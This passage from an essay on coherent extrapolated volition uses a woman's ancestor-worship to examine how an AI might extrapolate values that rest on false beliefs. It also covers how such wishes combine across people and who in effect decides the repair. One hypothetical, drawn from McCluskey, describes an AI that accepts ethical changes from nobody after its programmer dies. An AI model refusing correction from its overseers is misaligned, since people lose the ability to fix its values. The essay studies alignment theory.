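One way to decide which procedures deserve trust is to appeal to what the person thinks now. But Ana may have no opinion, or several that conflict. She might also have been brought up to believe that doubting the dead is wicked and that a good life is one in which nobody shakes your faith. Her present standards would then forbid the correction with which the extrapolation begins. Another way is to appeal to what she would think afterwards, but as Carlsmith says, "self-ratification is too cheap". Someone brainwashed into making paperclips could look back on the brainwashing as the moment they learned what matters. Ana would likewise approve of the route she had taken whether she took up remembrance or dropped her value, just as each of Yudkowsky's consistent agents had no wish to become another.

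Adding more checks doesn't help either. Carlsmith tries defining value as what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. A commenter on the essay more modestly proposes improving oneself in small steps, with each version approving the next. This seems a good way to avoid brainwashing. But if today's Ana won't hear any doubts about ghosts, the process stops at the first step. If she will, two chains of approved steps may lead to different wishes. The approvals would then give both wishes more authority, but wouldn't make either one the only possible result.

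G. E. Moore's open question argument also applies here. Ana could learn what she would want if she knew everything and still sensibly ask whether it was good. Arbital replies that an identity between goodness and extrapolated volition needn't be obvious and might take a lot of thought to recognise. That is a fair answer to the objection that the identity can't be true because it sounds doubtful, but it gives Ana no positive reason to accept the identity.

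Carlsmith ends by giving up the idea that idealised selves have this kind of authority. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to go along with that self: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." He would treat idealised selves as advisers, whom a person can heed or ignore. He restates the underlying worry in a later essay, where he says that if an ethical inquiry's endpoint is correct just because the inquiry leads there, the inquiry could veer off towards maximising bricks and be right as long as it kept going. On this view, Ana could learn from the dynamic what she would want, but she would still have to decide whether to want it.

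That goes further than the arguments require. People can also choose whether to listen to their doctor, and it may still be a mistake not to. Carlsmith's argument shows that Ana makes that kind of mistake by differing from an idealised self only if she already cares about something that the idealised self knows more about. She does care whether her ancestors are content, but it's much less clear what she cares about that would make the other Ana an expert on remembrance.

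### A robot that collects spare change

*Ontological crisis in humans*, a post by Wei Dai, considers the possibility that there is no answer to extrapolate to, rather than too many. He describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world consists of everyday objects, and its goal refers to coins. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goal no longer receives the kind of input it needs.

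He thinks people avoid crashing because they never fully replace their old picture. They still think in terms of themselves, other people and ordinary objects, and use physics only when it helps them predict something. This lets them care about pain without deciding which movements of particles constitute it. He doubts this will keep working if some people have a huge number of copies or merge into group minds.

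Wei Dai then raises the possibility that no solution exists. Many people dislike arbitrariness in morality, so a method for translating their values would have to be principled enough to satisfy them. But evolution put human pictures of the world together haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate values based on them. In that case, he suggests, feelings of nihilism would be legitimate.

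A commenter objects that the problem has too few constraints, not too many, so we should expect many translations rather than none. Both views could be right, because if several translations fit equally well, there is no principled reason to prefer any of them, and someone who requires one must reject them all. Whether Ana has many answers or none may then depend on how much arbitrariness she accepts.

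It's debatable how much this worry applies to ghosts. Wei Dai disagrees with the wiki entry *Ontological crisis*, which gives loss of faith as a clear example. He thinks a world with gods, people and matter isn't very different from one with just people and matter, since the second is the first with the number of gods set to zero. By this standard, Ana's crisis is very mild, because she only has to set the number of ghosts to zero. However, another commenter thinks it is far harder to deal with something unreal than with something that merely isn't fundamental, since whatever is real can at least be described in more basic terms. They are measuring different things. Ana's picture of the world hardly changes, but her wish was about the part that does change.

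Another suggestion from the discussion is that values about things in a mental map already concern the world, because a definite process leads from the world to the map. To evaluate a state of the world, you could work out what map it would produce and then apply the person's judgment to that map. This works well for warmth, since a hot bath produces a map with warmth in it, but it gives the wrong result for Ana. With her present way of making maps, an offering and the pill she refused both produce a map in which her ancestors are content. If her way of making maps is corrected, the map contains no ghosts for her to judge.

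### Who exists now in a distant galaxy

Ana might need only more time and information. But Peter McCluskey's *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes a case where he knows the relevant physics and still can't say how he would want the crisis resolved. A programmer gives an AI the ethical view that only people who exist at present matter. The programmer assumes Newton's physics, in which the whole universe shares a single present moment. The programmer then dies, and the AI accepts changes to its ethics from nobody else. Later, people from Earth settle distant galaxies, and the AI has to decide which of these people exist now.

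In relativity, the answer depends on how one is moving. Compared with someone at rest, an observer who moves at speed v towards a place at distance d will count as present there events that are later by about:

vd / c²

where c is the speed of light. A point on the Earth's equator moves at about 465 metres per second. For a galaxy 100 million light years away in the plane of the equator, the shift is about 155 years. Twelve hours later the same point is moving in the opposite direction, so the present moment in that galaxy has swung by about 310 years. An AI sitting on the equator could count a colonist as existing in the morning and not in the evening.

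McCluskey considers six ways the AI might respond:

- use its own state of motion, whatever that happens to be;
- pick one standard frame of reference for everybody, comparable to Universal Time;
- count only people whose births lie in its past light cone, the region from which light could already have reached it;
- count everyone born outside its future light cone, the region that light from it could still reach;
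- conclude that the correct morality ignores when people are born;
- conclude that the original view wouldn't achieve what the programmer wanted, and guess what he would have chosen without it.

The first option is closest to what the programmer said, and it produces the colonist whose moral relevance comes and goes. A standard frame avoids disagreements between copies of the AI, but the choice looks somewhat arbitrary. McCluskey thinks few supporters of the view would hold it because of the light cones. The last two options worry him because they take the AI's ethics out of people's control. He would choose the last one if the programmer would have abandoned his view. But he stipulates that the programmer would reasonably have thought another option served some of his own goals better, which makes the case harder.

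McCluskey's case is better evidence of indeterminacy than Ana's, because he doesn't yet have a preference even though he already knows that there is no universal present. The clause "knew more" would add nothing on that point. Still, he rejects the view he is asking about, so he may have less of a stake in it than the programmer did. He also reports his state of mind after writing a blog post, not after fifty years of growing up. His case shows that someone can remove the factual mistake and still have several reasonable repairs to choose from, but not that he would never come to prefer one.

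### Leaving the gaps alone

Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't require every question to have an answer. According to Arbital, a friendly AI should ignore the cases where extrapolation fails to give a coherent result. If people agree about not being eaten by paperclip-making machines but differ over pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machines from eating anyone and leave the toppings alone. If extrapolation fails everywhere, the programmers probably chose a silly way to extrapolate and should think again.

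This is good advice when the gap has clear limits. The AI could leave Ana's offerings to her and still protect her from fire and illness, since her wishes about those don't depend on ghosts. The advice would be less useful for the people Demski imagined, who justify nearly all their values by their ancestors' ghosts. Their gap could include honesty, work and family, so an AI that ignored it would ignore most of their lives.

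Rethinking the method also carries a risk. Arbital warns against making a dozen attempts at defining CEV, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. If the programmers reject a method because nobody would end up wanting to avoid the paperclip machines, they are using a present value to judge the extrapolation. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable, since people should be able to question a method that would take away something they cherish. But this kind of test works best where their present values are clear. Neither the programmers nor Ana can say in advance what a correct result about ghosts would look like, so they can't use it to test the method.

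Carlsmith also argues for tolerating some vagueness. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. His possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. Similarly, no plausible extrapolation of Ana ends up wanting to torture her cousins, so extrapolation can rule out many answers even if it doesn't produce a unique one.

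### Acting on what every route supports

The natural way to use this is to let the AI act only on wishes that every acceptable route supports. Let A be the set of acceptable routes and W(r) the set of things Ana would want done after route r. The AI may do whatever belongs to:

⋂ W(r), for all r in A

This has the same form as the earlier rule for deciding when an AI can act without asking, except that every Ana must want the action, whereas the earlier rule required only that each would accept it. The attitudes below are illustrative.

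| | After turning to remembrance | After turning to the living | After dropping the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the diary and photographs safe | Wants it | Wants it | Doesn't mind |
| Pay for the yearly family feast | Wants it | Wants it | Objects to the cost |
| Spend a tenth of her income on incense | Wants it | Objects | Objects |
| Keep her children safe | Wants it | Wants it | Wants it |

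If remembrance and the living are the only acceptable endings, the AI can give Ana substantial help under the rule. It can look after the diary, arrange the feast and protect her children without deciding which Ana is the real one. The feast is a particularly good result because both Anas want it, one for her grandmother's sake and the other for her cousins'.

If dropping the value is also acceptable, the only wish left in the intersection is for the children to be safe, which Ana wanted independently of ghosts. If she drops the value, she no longer has any wishes that depend on it, so no such wish can appear in every set. Adding a route to A can never make the intersection larger, and adding this one removes everything the old value contributed. The rule then gives the same result as dropping the value, although it was supposed to be neutral between the routes.

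One could relax the rule so that the AI acts if at least one Ana wants something and none objects. The diary and photographs would be safe, because the Ana who dropped the value doesn't mind. The feast would still not happen, because that Ana would rather spend the money on something else. The AI would honour Ana's old value only where doing so was free, although she had been willing to spend a tenth of her income on it.

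Another option is to pick one acceptable route at random. This gives Ana a definite result and prevents any single route from blocking it. If she would be reasonably happy with all of them, this might be good enough. But the choice between her grandmother's memory and her cousins would then depend on chance, and it would be hard to tell Ana that the result was what she wanted all along.

Dropping is one of the more natural responses to learning that something doesn't exist, so it is hard to exclude from the acceptable routes, even though excluding it would be convenient. (Who gets to decide which routes are acceptable is a separate problem.) A person who only ever wanted ghosts to be content if there were any has nothing further to do for them after learning that there are none. The best argument for excluding dropping in Ana's case is that she loved her grandmother, and if she stopped caring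 about her entirely, she would lose more than a false belief. But that argument only excludes routes on which she loses the love, and she could love her grandmother and still think that the dead need nothing from her.

The rule works better for some incoherent values than for values about ghosts. One example is the man who thinks people deserve punishment only for choices that are free in the impossible sense. After reflection, he might accept a more modest kind of freedom, in which people act for their own reasons and nobody forces them. He might instead keep punishment only to discourage crime, or decide that nobody deserves to suffer. He would refuse to punish a cashier who hands over money at gunpoint under all three positions, because she was forced, because punishing her would discourage nothing, or because nobody deserves it. But the three positions give different answers about whether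 the robber deserves to suffer. An AI acting on what they share could protect the cashier, but it would have no view on what the robber deserves.

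## Agreement between people who believed in different things

The cashier is safe because three possible versions of one man agree about her. CEV depends on the same sort of agreement among everyone alive, and many of them start out believing in different things that don't exist. Ana's neighbour Tomas belongs to a church that teaches that the dead are with God and that God forbids offerings to anyone else. He wants her to close her shrine. Let us assume he is as wrong about God as she is about ghosts. An AI that extrapolated them both would have to find out whether they still wanted any of the same things.

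### How the wishes add up

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point in question, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people "actively agree", and as they back the wish with stronger emotions or "more settled philosophy". It falls as more people disagree, although opponents who contradict themselves lower it less. He also wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create.

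In a comment in August 2008, Yudkowsky denied that CEV is a forecast that people's extrapolated wishes will agree, though the name can sound like one. He wrote that a Friendly AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of what it extrapolates. So if Ana and Tomas never agreed about the dead, the AI would have less to act on, but that wouldn't refute CEV.

By the time Yudkowsky finished the essay, he had demoted the rules for weighing wishes, among others, to "auxiliary dynamics". He worried that people could never remove a rule requiring compromise if removing it also took compromise, and he preferred to let a strong enough win rewrite the whole procedure. But the initial dynamic still has to combine billions of people's wishes to learn what should replace it, and the essay gives no other rule for this.

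### Sixty per cent against ten

In the essay's example, 60% of humanity has a minor, muddled preference, and a strong, unmuddled preference of 10% might counter it. Yudkowsky doesn't say how much muddle should count against a wish. Suppose that both groups care equally strongly and that the AI multiplies the majority's share by a discount for muddle. The discounts here are illustrative:

- With a discount of 0.1, the majority counts for 60 × 0.1 = 6, and loses to the minority's 10.
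- With a discount of 0.2, it counts for 60 × 0.2 = 12, and wins.

Each person's wishes are the same in both cases, but the result changes when the discount passes one sixth, so whoever sets the discount decides the outcome. If the majority also cares only half as much, its total falls from 12 to 6 and it loses again. A rule that makes blocking easier than acting would require someone to choose another number.

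People with a false ontology can lose influence under these rules if learning the truth leaves them torn. The discount applies to extrapolated wishes, so Ana wouldn't lose influence merely for having believed in ghosts. In a town of 100 people, for example, 40 might once have thought that a planned road through an old graveyard would anger the dead. Now that they know better, they would feel foolish if they blocked it and guilty if they allowed it. Another 20 people never had any views about the dead and want the road, and the other 40 don't care. With a discount of 0.4, the former believers count for 16 against the supporters' 20, so the road goes ahead. Before the correction, they would have outweighed the supporters by 40 to 20.

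If the same forty people had quickly settled on the doctrine that the dead live on in the places they loved, they would have kept their full weight, and perhaps gained some for having a stable philosophy. The rule therefore gives more weight to people who adjust easily to the truth, and it would be strange to think that they always cared more seriously about the dead than people who struggle with it.

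The discount has some justification, because someone who will complain whether or not the road goes ahead can't be satisfied either way, and overruling them seems less bad than overruling someone who could be satisfied. But a person can be muddled about the road and clear about a related matter. All forty may want the builders to move the bones carefully first, and the road's supporters may not mind. Yudkowsky requires only that wishes be unmuddled "in the domain of agreement", so the former believers' influence depends on whether the dynamic considers the road as a whole or the bones separately.

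Ana might also complain that these sums leave out the people she cares about most, because CEV counts only people alive now. Arbital considers adding the dead and answers that the living can include them later if they would judge this fair after extrapolation. If they would not, it adds, the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". Before her correction, Ana believes that her ancestors might do that. She would presumably accept the rule once she knew the truth. But the programmers have to decide whom to count before they extrapolate anyone, and programmers who believed in ghosts might have chosen differently.

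### How Ana and Tomas could come to agree

Tomas objects to the shrine because he thinks God forbids it, and Ana keeps it because she thinks her ancestors need it. If both learn the truth, their quarrel could end in any of the following ways.

| | What Ana wants afterwards | What Tomas wants afterwards | What the AI can act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared concern beneath the beliefs | That the town remembers her grandmother | That the town remembers his parents | A wish to preserve the memory of the dead |
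| The same replacement | A yearly reading of names, because it brings her cousins together | The same reading, because it humbles him as church did | A wish for the reading |
| Both values drop out | Nothing concerning the dead | Nothing concerning the dead | Nothing |

If Ana and Tomas share a concern, they wanted much the same thing all along but pictured it differently. If they only accept the same replacement, they may have had nothing in common before. The reading of names happens to serve something each of them already cared about, family for her and humility for him. If both values drop out, they stop quarrelling, but nothing either of them wanted for the dead survives.

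An AI that only measured conflict would give all three results the same excellent score. Yudkowsky's definition does better, since people have to "actively agree" to create coherence, and two people who have both stopped caring don't. But people who lose a value also stop opposing the wishes that conflicted with it, which makes it easier for others to get what they want. If Ana and Tomas had both been firmly against the road, for their different reasons, its supporters would now face two fewer opponents.

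Agreement on a replacement can also come from the replacement rule rather than from people's views. The fixed rule that turns every wish about the dead into a wish for remembrance will make Ana and Tomas agree. The AI might then count millions of former believers as independent supporters of remembrance, even though the programmers chose it for them.

The clause "had grown up farther together" creates a subtler version of this. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, and adds that it may leave out influences people would judge not worth having, such as the most appealing trash television. Suppose a charming theory about death spreads among the newly disillusioned, and Ana and Tomas both adopt it. The theory may deal with their loss better than anything they could have thought of alone, or they may have gone along with their neighbours, as they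 did when they first acquired their beliefs. Counting the theory's supporters doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Programmers who expect their faith to win

Ana and Tomas might still agree on a procedure for ending their quarrel, even if nobody knows how it will end. The 2004 essay explores this with an extreme case in which al-Qaeda programmers are about to build the first superintelligence. Yudkowsky supposes that they keep al-Qaeda's morals but are brilliant, cautious, and terrified of ruining the future of Islam through their own error. To find safeguards, they ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in the same position. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that he could accept and that could still free him from his deepest mistakes, and they would have to follow it themselves.

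Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate a wiser version of himself rather than trust his present self. Since even that might not correct his errors, they would tell him to include the whole world. They couldn't tell him to include only Muslims. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they would also want him to extrapolate quite far, despite muddled opposition, until he reached what they expect to find, "the coherence of all seeing the light of Islam".

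Here the muddle discount helps persuade people who expect to benefit from it. The programmers assume the muddled opponents will be unbelievers who haven't yet seen the truth. An atheist might accept the same discount because he assumes the muddled people will be believers.

Arbital defends this sort of agreement with a story about two physicists whose figures for the mass of the electron differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants an AI with the other's figure built in, and both would dislike a compromise. They can still agree on an AI that weighs evidence and prefers simple explanations, although each expects it to reach a different result. Similarly, Yudkowsky writes that if the Pnakotic Manuscripts, a sacred text from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, really are the source of all goodness, "you're covered". If a scripture is true, its believers should have nothing to fear from people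 learning more.

The comparison suits the question of whether God exists, because the answer doesn't depend on Tomas or Ana. It is less helpful for deciding what they should do about the dead if they are both wrong, because there may be no further fact, like the electron's mass, that settles that question.

It's also doubtful whether people have really consented to a procedure if they accept it only because they expect to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the devout programmers and the atheist each value a future that vindicates them at 100, a future that vindicates the other side at 0, and carrying on without any agreement at 60. Each side is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 90 from the procedure and accepts it. But they can't both have a 90% chance, and if they talked it over and settled on even odds, each would expect only 50 and neither would accept.

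People consent to other procedures on these terms. Two neighbours can take a boundary dispute to court while each is confident of winning, and the loser still has to move the fence. This seems fair because both knew they could lose and had some idea of what losing would be like. The devout programmers meet that standard if they have seriously considered that the future might be godless and have decided to accept it, but not if they regard a godless result as proof that the machine is broken.

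Yudkowsky seems to doubt that the programmers would still consent if they knew the outcome. He wouldn't want them to look ahead and discover that "we'll all end up as atheists", because they would be tempted to meddle. He would rather they went on imagining Islam triumphant. Arbital likewise concedes that people can agree on a method more easily before the AI has an answer, or if it never tells them. Agreeing without knowing the outcome may be a good way to prevent a fight over who controls the AI, but it makes the consent worth less. Ana refused a pill that would have kept her content by leaving her mistaken, and the programmers might object for the same reason to an agreement that depends on their not knowing the outcome.

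### Whether to expect agreement

The best reason to expect some agreement is that many religious quarrels concern facts. If Tomas objects to the shrine only because he believes God forbids it, he will lose interest in closing it once he stops believing that, without anyone having to persuade him to be more tolerant.

A LessWrong writer called Habryka is much more optimistic in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He imagines Putin with everything he wants, no need to cling to power, and the chance to become wiser and learn any fact he likes. Habryka guesses that in those conditions nearly everyone, including most of the people we call bad, would want a world full of flourishing people. He thinks that much of what looks like evil in dictators comes from what they have to do to stay in power, and that Putin has friends, people he loves, and a sense of beauty much like other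 people's. Habryka allows that what people want might still diverge radically, and he would still prefer an AI with his own values.

One commenter pointed out that this concerns a single person, so it is about extrapolated volition rather than coherent extrapolated volition. But if Habryka is right, the wishes of very different people should overlap a good deal, and an AI acting on the shared wishes would have a lot to do.

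Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, doubts this because of religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka answers that hardly anyone with an intact mind would keep such a belief after learning everything there is to know. Ruthenis replies that the wish may not depend on the belief. A zealot who wanted people in hell because God wanted it would lose the wish along with the belief, but the wish would survive if hell had become part of the zealot's picture of a just world. Someone else in the thread points out that a normal part of human values can still be "reliably discarded under reflection". That's true, but it doesn't show that zealots would discard this wish.

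Agreement may depend heavily on whether people change their minds alone or together. Elsewhere in the discussion of his post, Habryka disputes an estimate that the world contains more than 500 million ideological fanatics. He says that people are fundamentalists because those around them are, and that very few would remain so if their neighbours stopped agreeing with them. His opponent replies that some people would find changing their minds more painful than anything else, and that an ideology can last a long time if it keeps its followers in a stable social group. CEV extrapolates everyone together, which helps Habryka's case if whole congregations learn the truth at once, but might hurt it if their members comfort one another by agreeing to ignore what they have learned.

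Some believers might also refuse to let the extrapolation get that far. In the comments on a reply to Habryka, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), one person suggests that religious people might lock in their present values so that they never lose their faith. CEV seems to allow this, because it extrapolates people the way they wish to be extrapolated. Another commenter notes that about three quarters of humanity identify with a religion, and fears that many would take disproof badly and might have the AI create their deity, then make everyone forget it had done so. Both are guesses about what people would do in a situation nobody has been in.

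A more hopeful participant in the same discussion argued that even tastes rest on hidden beliefs, since people stop liking a food after it poisons them. Someone objected that a person might know all the facts and keep a hatred anyway, because feeling superior is pleasant. The hopeful participant replied that whether someone is superior is a fact, and that a person who enjoys the feeling could learn that they aren't. On this view, hatreds should fade as people learn more.

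Evolution may not have given everyone the same starting point either. A commenter on Habryka's post suggests that psychopaths could have an advantage while they are rare, as the rarer sex in a population does, because other people don't know how to deal with them. Natural selection might then always preserve some psychopaths, and more knowledge needn't bring their values closer to other people's.

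One optimist in the thread thinks there may be an "attractor around love and kindness" that people approach as they grow wiser, because so much cruelty comes from fear, hurt or confusion. But he adds that this probably depends on which kinds of wisdom increase, by how much, and in what order. Another commenter says that nobody can judge how Putin's extrapolation would turn out until someone defines the procedure exactly. This objection applies to the pessimists as much as to Habryka. Until then, the argument is mostly about what people are like, and each side can imagine a procedure that suits it.

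People could also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky worries that perhaps only 20% of people care about niceness, and that the other 80% would vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. When a questioner felt uneasy about this but couldn't say why, Yudkowsky suggested that they must believe in rights that hold whatever anyone thinks. But he wrote that an AI could learn of such rights only from the people who perceive them, so a majority that didn't perceive them might win. Like Tomas's God, these rights are supposed to settle what everyone must do regardless of their opinions, but in either case CEV can only count the believers.

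A tiny minority could be just as dangerous if the AI combined wishes by bargaining. Arbital suggests that something like Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which each view spends limited influence on what matters most to it, could let a few determined vegans protect animals. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, if the bargaining fails, a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want Hell for everyone else, that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, and that an empty future is worth 0. If the talks fail, the other 99% can expect:

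0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

If bargaining starts from a random dictator, the other 99% expect an outcome slightly worse than nothing, so they would let the 1% use every resource in the universe in return for not creating Hell. Muddle wouldn't weaken the minority's position, because a zealot who still wants Hell after years of reflection may be perfectly clear about it. Under the essay's rules, the 99% could easily block Hell, since they outnumber the zealots and blocking takes less agreement than acting. Yudkowsky concludes that the bargaining shouldn't start from a random dictator, and that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

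## Who decides the repair: the people, the programmers or the AI

Anyone who implements CEV has to settle many questions about Ana before combining her wishes with other people's. Her own mind, the programmers' instructions and the AI's understanding of both could each determine what happens to her wish about ghosts. Yudkowsky wants her mind to determine it. He writes in the 2004 essay that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also counts it as an advantage of CEV that humanity never hands its destiny to an external god, even a kind one.

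### Five choices

An extrapolation of Ana involves at least five choices that her present mind may not settle.

| Choice | In Ana's case | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Which of her states are beliefs and which are values | Whether "the dead are still family" is a mistake or a commitment | The AI, using what it learned in training |
| How to put the facts to her | "There are no ghosts", or "your ancestors live on only in you" | The AI |
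| Which routes count | Whether she learns the facts before or after she reflects | The programmers at first, then perhaps an extrapolated Ana |
| When to stop | After one year or after fifty | The programmers, and indirectly everyone else |
| How to express the result in the AI's own concepts | Which events count as honouring her grandmother's memory | The AI |

The AI appears so often because the programmers can't write out the answers in advance. Yudkowsky thinks extrapolating anyone's volition with ordinary programming would be hopeless, and speaks of "choosing and teaching" a generally intelligent AI to do it. The programmers would choose mathematical frameworks, targets and training exercises, and might never mention ghosts. When the AI has to classify one of Ana's convictions, it will do what it has learned to do in such cases.

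Ana has never had to say whether "the dead are still family" is a belief or a value, but a lot can depend on how the AI classifies it. The AI may correct the conviction along with the belief in ghosts if it treats both as beliefs. If it treats the conviction as a value, the conviction survives, and so may a duty to the dead.

The programmers have more control over when to stop. Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree, without running into vetoes from their more distant selves. If that fails, the AI tries one other order of evaluation, and if that fails too, it concludes that humanity doesn't want anything. He keeps the search small so that nobody can try hundreds of methods until one gives a result they like. But under this rule, the AI might stop Ana's extrapolation when she agrees with other people, even if she hasn't finished thinking. If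 she would drop her value after ten years and return to it after thirty, which version of her the AI uses could depend on her neighbours' progress.

The AI also has to act on the result. Suppose Ana ends up wanting it to preserve her grandmother's memory. An AI that treats memories as stored information might put a durable copy of the diary in a vault and stop there, when Ana may have meant for somebody to read it.

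### What Ana's behaviour leaves open

Fred wanted a diamond and asked for box A because he wrongly guessed it was there. His value is easy to tell from his error, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone never determines how to separate the two.

They describe a person by two things. A reward function R scores how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner p turns those scores into a policy π, which is a complete account of what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all the person's biases, lapses of memory and false beliefs. An explanation of someone's behaviour fits if:

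p(R) = π

The AI in their proof already knows the policy π perfectly, so it can't learn anything more by watching for longer. Even so, every reward function R fits the observed behaviour, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always returns π.

In Ana's case, the following explanations all predict the same behaviour, including her offerings and what she says about her ancestors.

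| What Ana values | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Her ancestors' contentment | Sensibly, apart from believing in ghosts |
| Doing whatever she in fact does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habit, which her values don't affect |
| Her ancestors' misery | As the first Ana would if she valued the opposite |

An AI that accepted the first explanation would have a mistaken belief to correct, while one that accepted the second would find no mistake and supply more incense. If the AI has no idea which reward function is right, it can't rely on caution either, because whatever it does, its result under some reward function will fall short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

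Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to generate Ana's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. The second and third explanations are barely longer than that description. The fourth is about as long as the first, since the two differ only by a couple of minus signs.

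The first explanation is probably longer than the second and third, although they argue for this and don't prove it. It has to specify exactly how each bias affects each decision, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A standard way to prefer simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for each additional bit of length. If the sensible account of Ana were ten bits longer than the one about habit, it would start out 1,024 times less probable. (The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the sensible account could be the shortest of all.)

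Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, which it can't derive from observation alone. They don't despair over this, because people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. An AI that used these assumptions would understand Fred.

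It might do less well with Ana. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer changes the order of the questions. Ana's family might call her dutiful while a stranger might call her mistaken, and an AI's extrapolation would start in a different place depending on which of them it learned from.

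### Looking inside the mind

The proof assumes that the AI knows only what Ana would do, but Yudkowsky imagines an AI that might have a complete readout of her brain. Two people could behave alike for different reasons, and a readout could show the difference. If Ana's brain contained a detailed picture of her grandmother being pleased, and that picture caused her decision to light the incense, the theory that she values nothing would look absurd. So the proof doesn't show that an AI with access to her brain must fail to work out what she values.

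*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) contains a version of the result that suggests what a readout might contribute. Using H for information entropy, it says that values and planner together hold more information than behaviour does:

H(R, p) > H(π)

According to the paper, an AI that also knew the planner could work out the values. For Ana, the AI would have to find out how her brain turns what she wants into what she does, and then reason backwards from the offerings. This works only if the planner responds to values, since a fixed habit would produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.

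But the AI would have to recognise the planner in the readout first. A readout might show that "the dead are still family" makes Ana light incense, changes slowly, and grows stronger at funerals. It wouldn't label the conviction as a belief or a value. People's brains may be organised so that the difference is usually obvious, as it seems to be for Fred's guess and his wish for a diamond. When it isn't, the AI still needs an assumption to tell them apart, and more measurements of Ana may only describe the ambiguous state in finer detail.

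### The case that the AI does the repair

The dynamic is meant to give Ana the truth, but the AI knows the truth in its own concepts and has to translate some of what it knows into terms she can understand. It needs a view of what she means by "ghost" to tell her that there are none, and it has to choose among many accurate descriptions of what there is instead. The facts allow several repairs, so whoever translates can favour one of them without saying anything false.

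The instructions are no more neutral than the facts. Arbital concedes that "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem value-laden, but suggests a way to build CEV anyway. The programmers might first need an AI that does what they know they mean, which they could then tell to carry out CEV. Even this simpler goal, "Do What I Know I Mean", would be too complicated to specify formally, so they would have to teach it using another system that learns goals. What "know more" meant for Ana would then depend on what these systems had learned.

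Limits on simulation would give the AI still more to fill in. A sufficiently detailed model of Ana might be a conscious person, and Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to create people in order to question them. He worries that a ban on conscious models could bias the extrapolation systematically or block it on particular moral questions. Ana's case seems vulnerable to this problem because so much depends on how she would grieve. If the model can't grieve, the AI has to predict the effects of her grief some other way, perhaps from how other bereaved people behaved. If it underestimates her grief even slightly, it may wrongly conclude that she would get over her ancestors within a week.

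All of this can happen even if the AI has no wishes of its own about the dead. A translator with no stake in a contract can still change its meaning by choosing the wrong word, and Ana couldn't read the original to check.

### The case that the AI only predicts

Yudkowsky intends the programmers to set up the question so that approximating the answer is "a question of simple fact". On this view, Ana would do the repair, and the AI reports what she would do. Similarly, Arbital's two physicists, who disagree about the electron's mass, can leave the figure to an AI. If the AI agrees with one of them, it hasn't decided how heavy electrons are, even though it had to use its own concepts to find out.

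Yudkowsky similarly says that when people who fear CEV imagine a dreadful outcome and recoil from it, extrapolated volition draws on the part of them that recoils. The AI doesn't need its own standard, because it can predict how Ana would react to each possible future. If she would find a vault containing an unread diary a poor way to honour her grandmother, a good prediction will include her disappointment.

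This is a strong reply wherever Ana's mind settles the matter. A lawyer who correctly predicts how a judge will rule hasn't decided the case. But suppose the judge never hears the case and everyone acts on the lawyer's prediction. This makes little difference if the law is clear, but if the judge could have ruled either way, the lawyer's guess has in effect become the ruling.

Ana resembles the second judge to the extent that her final choice depends on which conversation she has. The AI can accurately predict both that she would choose remembrance after one conversation and that she would drop her value after another. But choosing which conversation to act on isn't a prediction about her, unless she has some view about how she would like to find out.

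### How people deal with things that turn out not to exist

In the discussion of Wentworth's post on the pointers problem, one commenter argued that nobody should impose a solution from outside, because people have their own preferences about how to handle a lost concept. They have plenty of practice, since they keep finding that things they valued don't exist. The commenter wanted the AI to learn how people think they should deal with this, which may differ from what they usually do.

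Suppose Ana's family used to drink a yearly toast to a great-uncle who, they believed, had built the dam that saved a village from a flood. Ten years ago, a cousin discovered from the parish records that the great-uncle had never existed. The family kept the toast but now drink it to the people who really built the dam. If Ana is glad they did this, an AI has some evidence of how she likes to repair a value. If she went along with it but has always thought it slightly dishonest, the AI should learn something different, even though she behaved the same way at the table.

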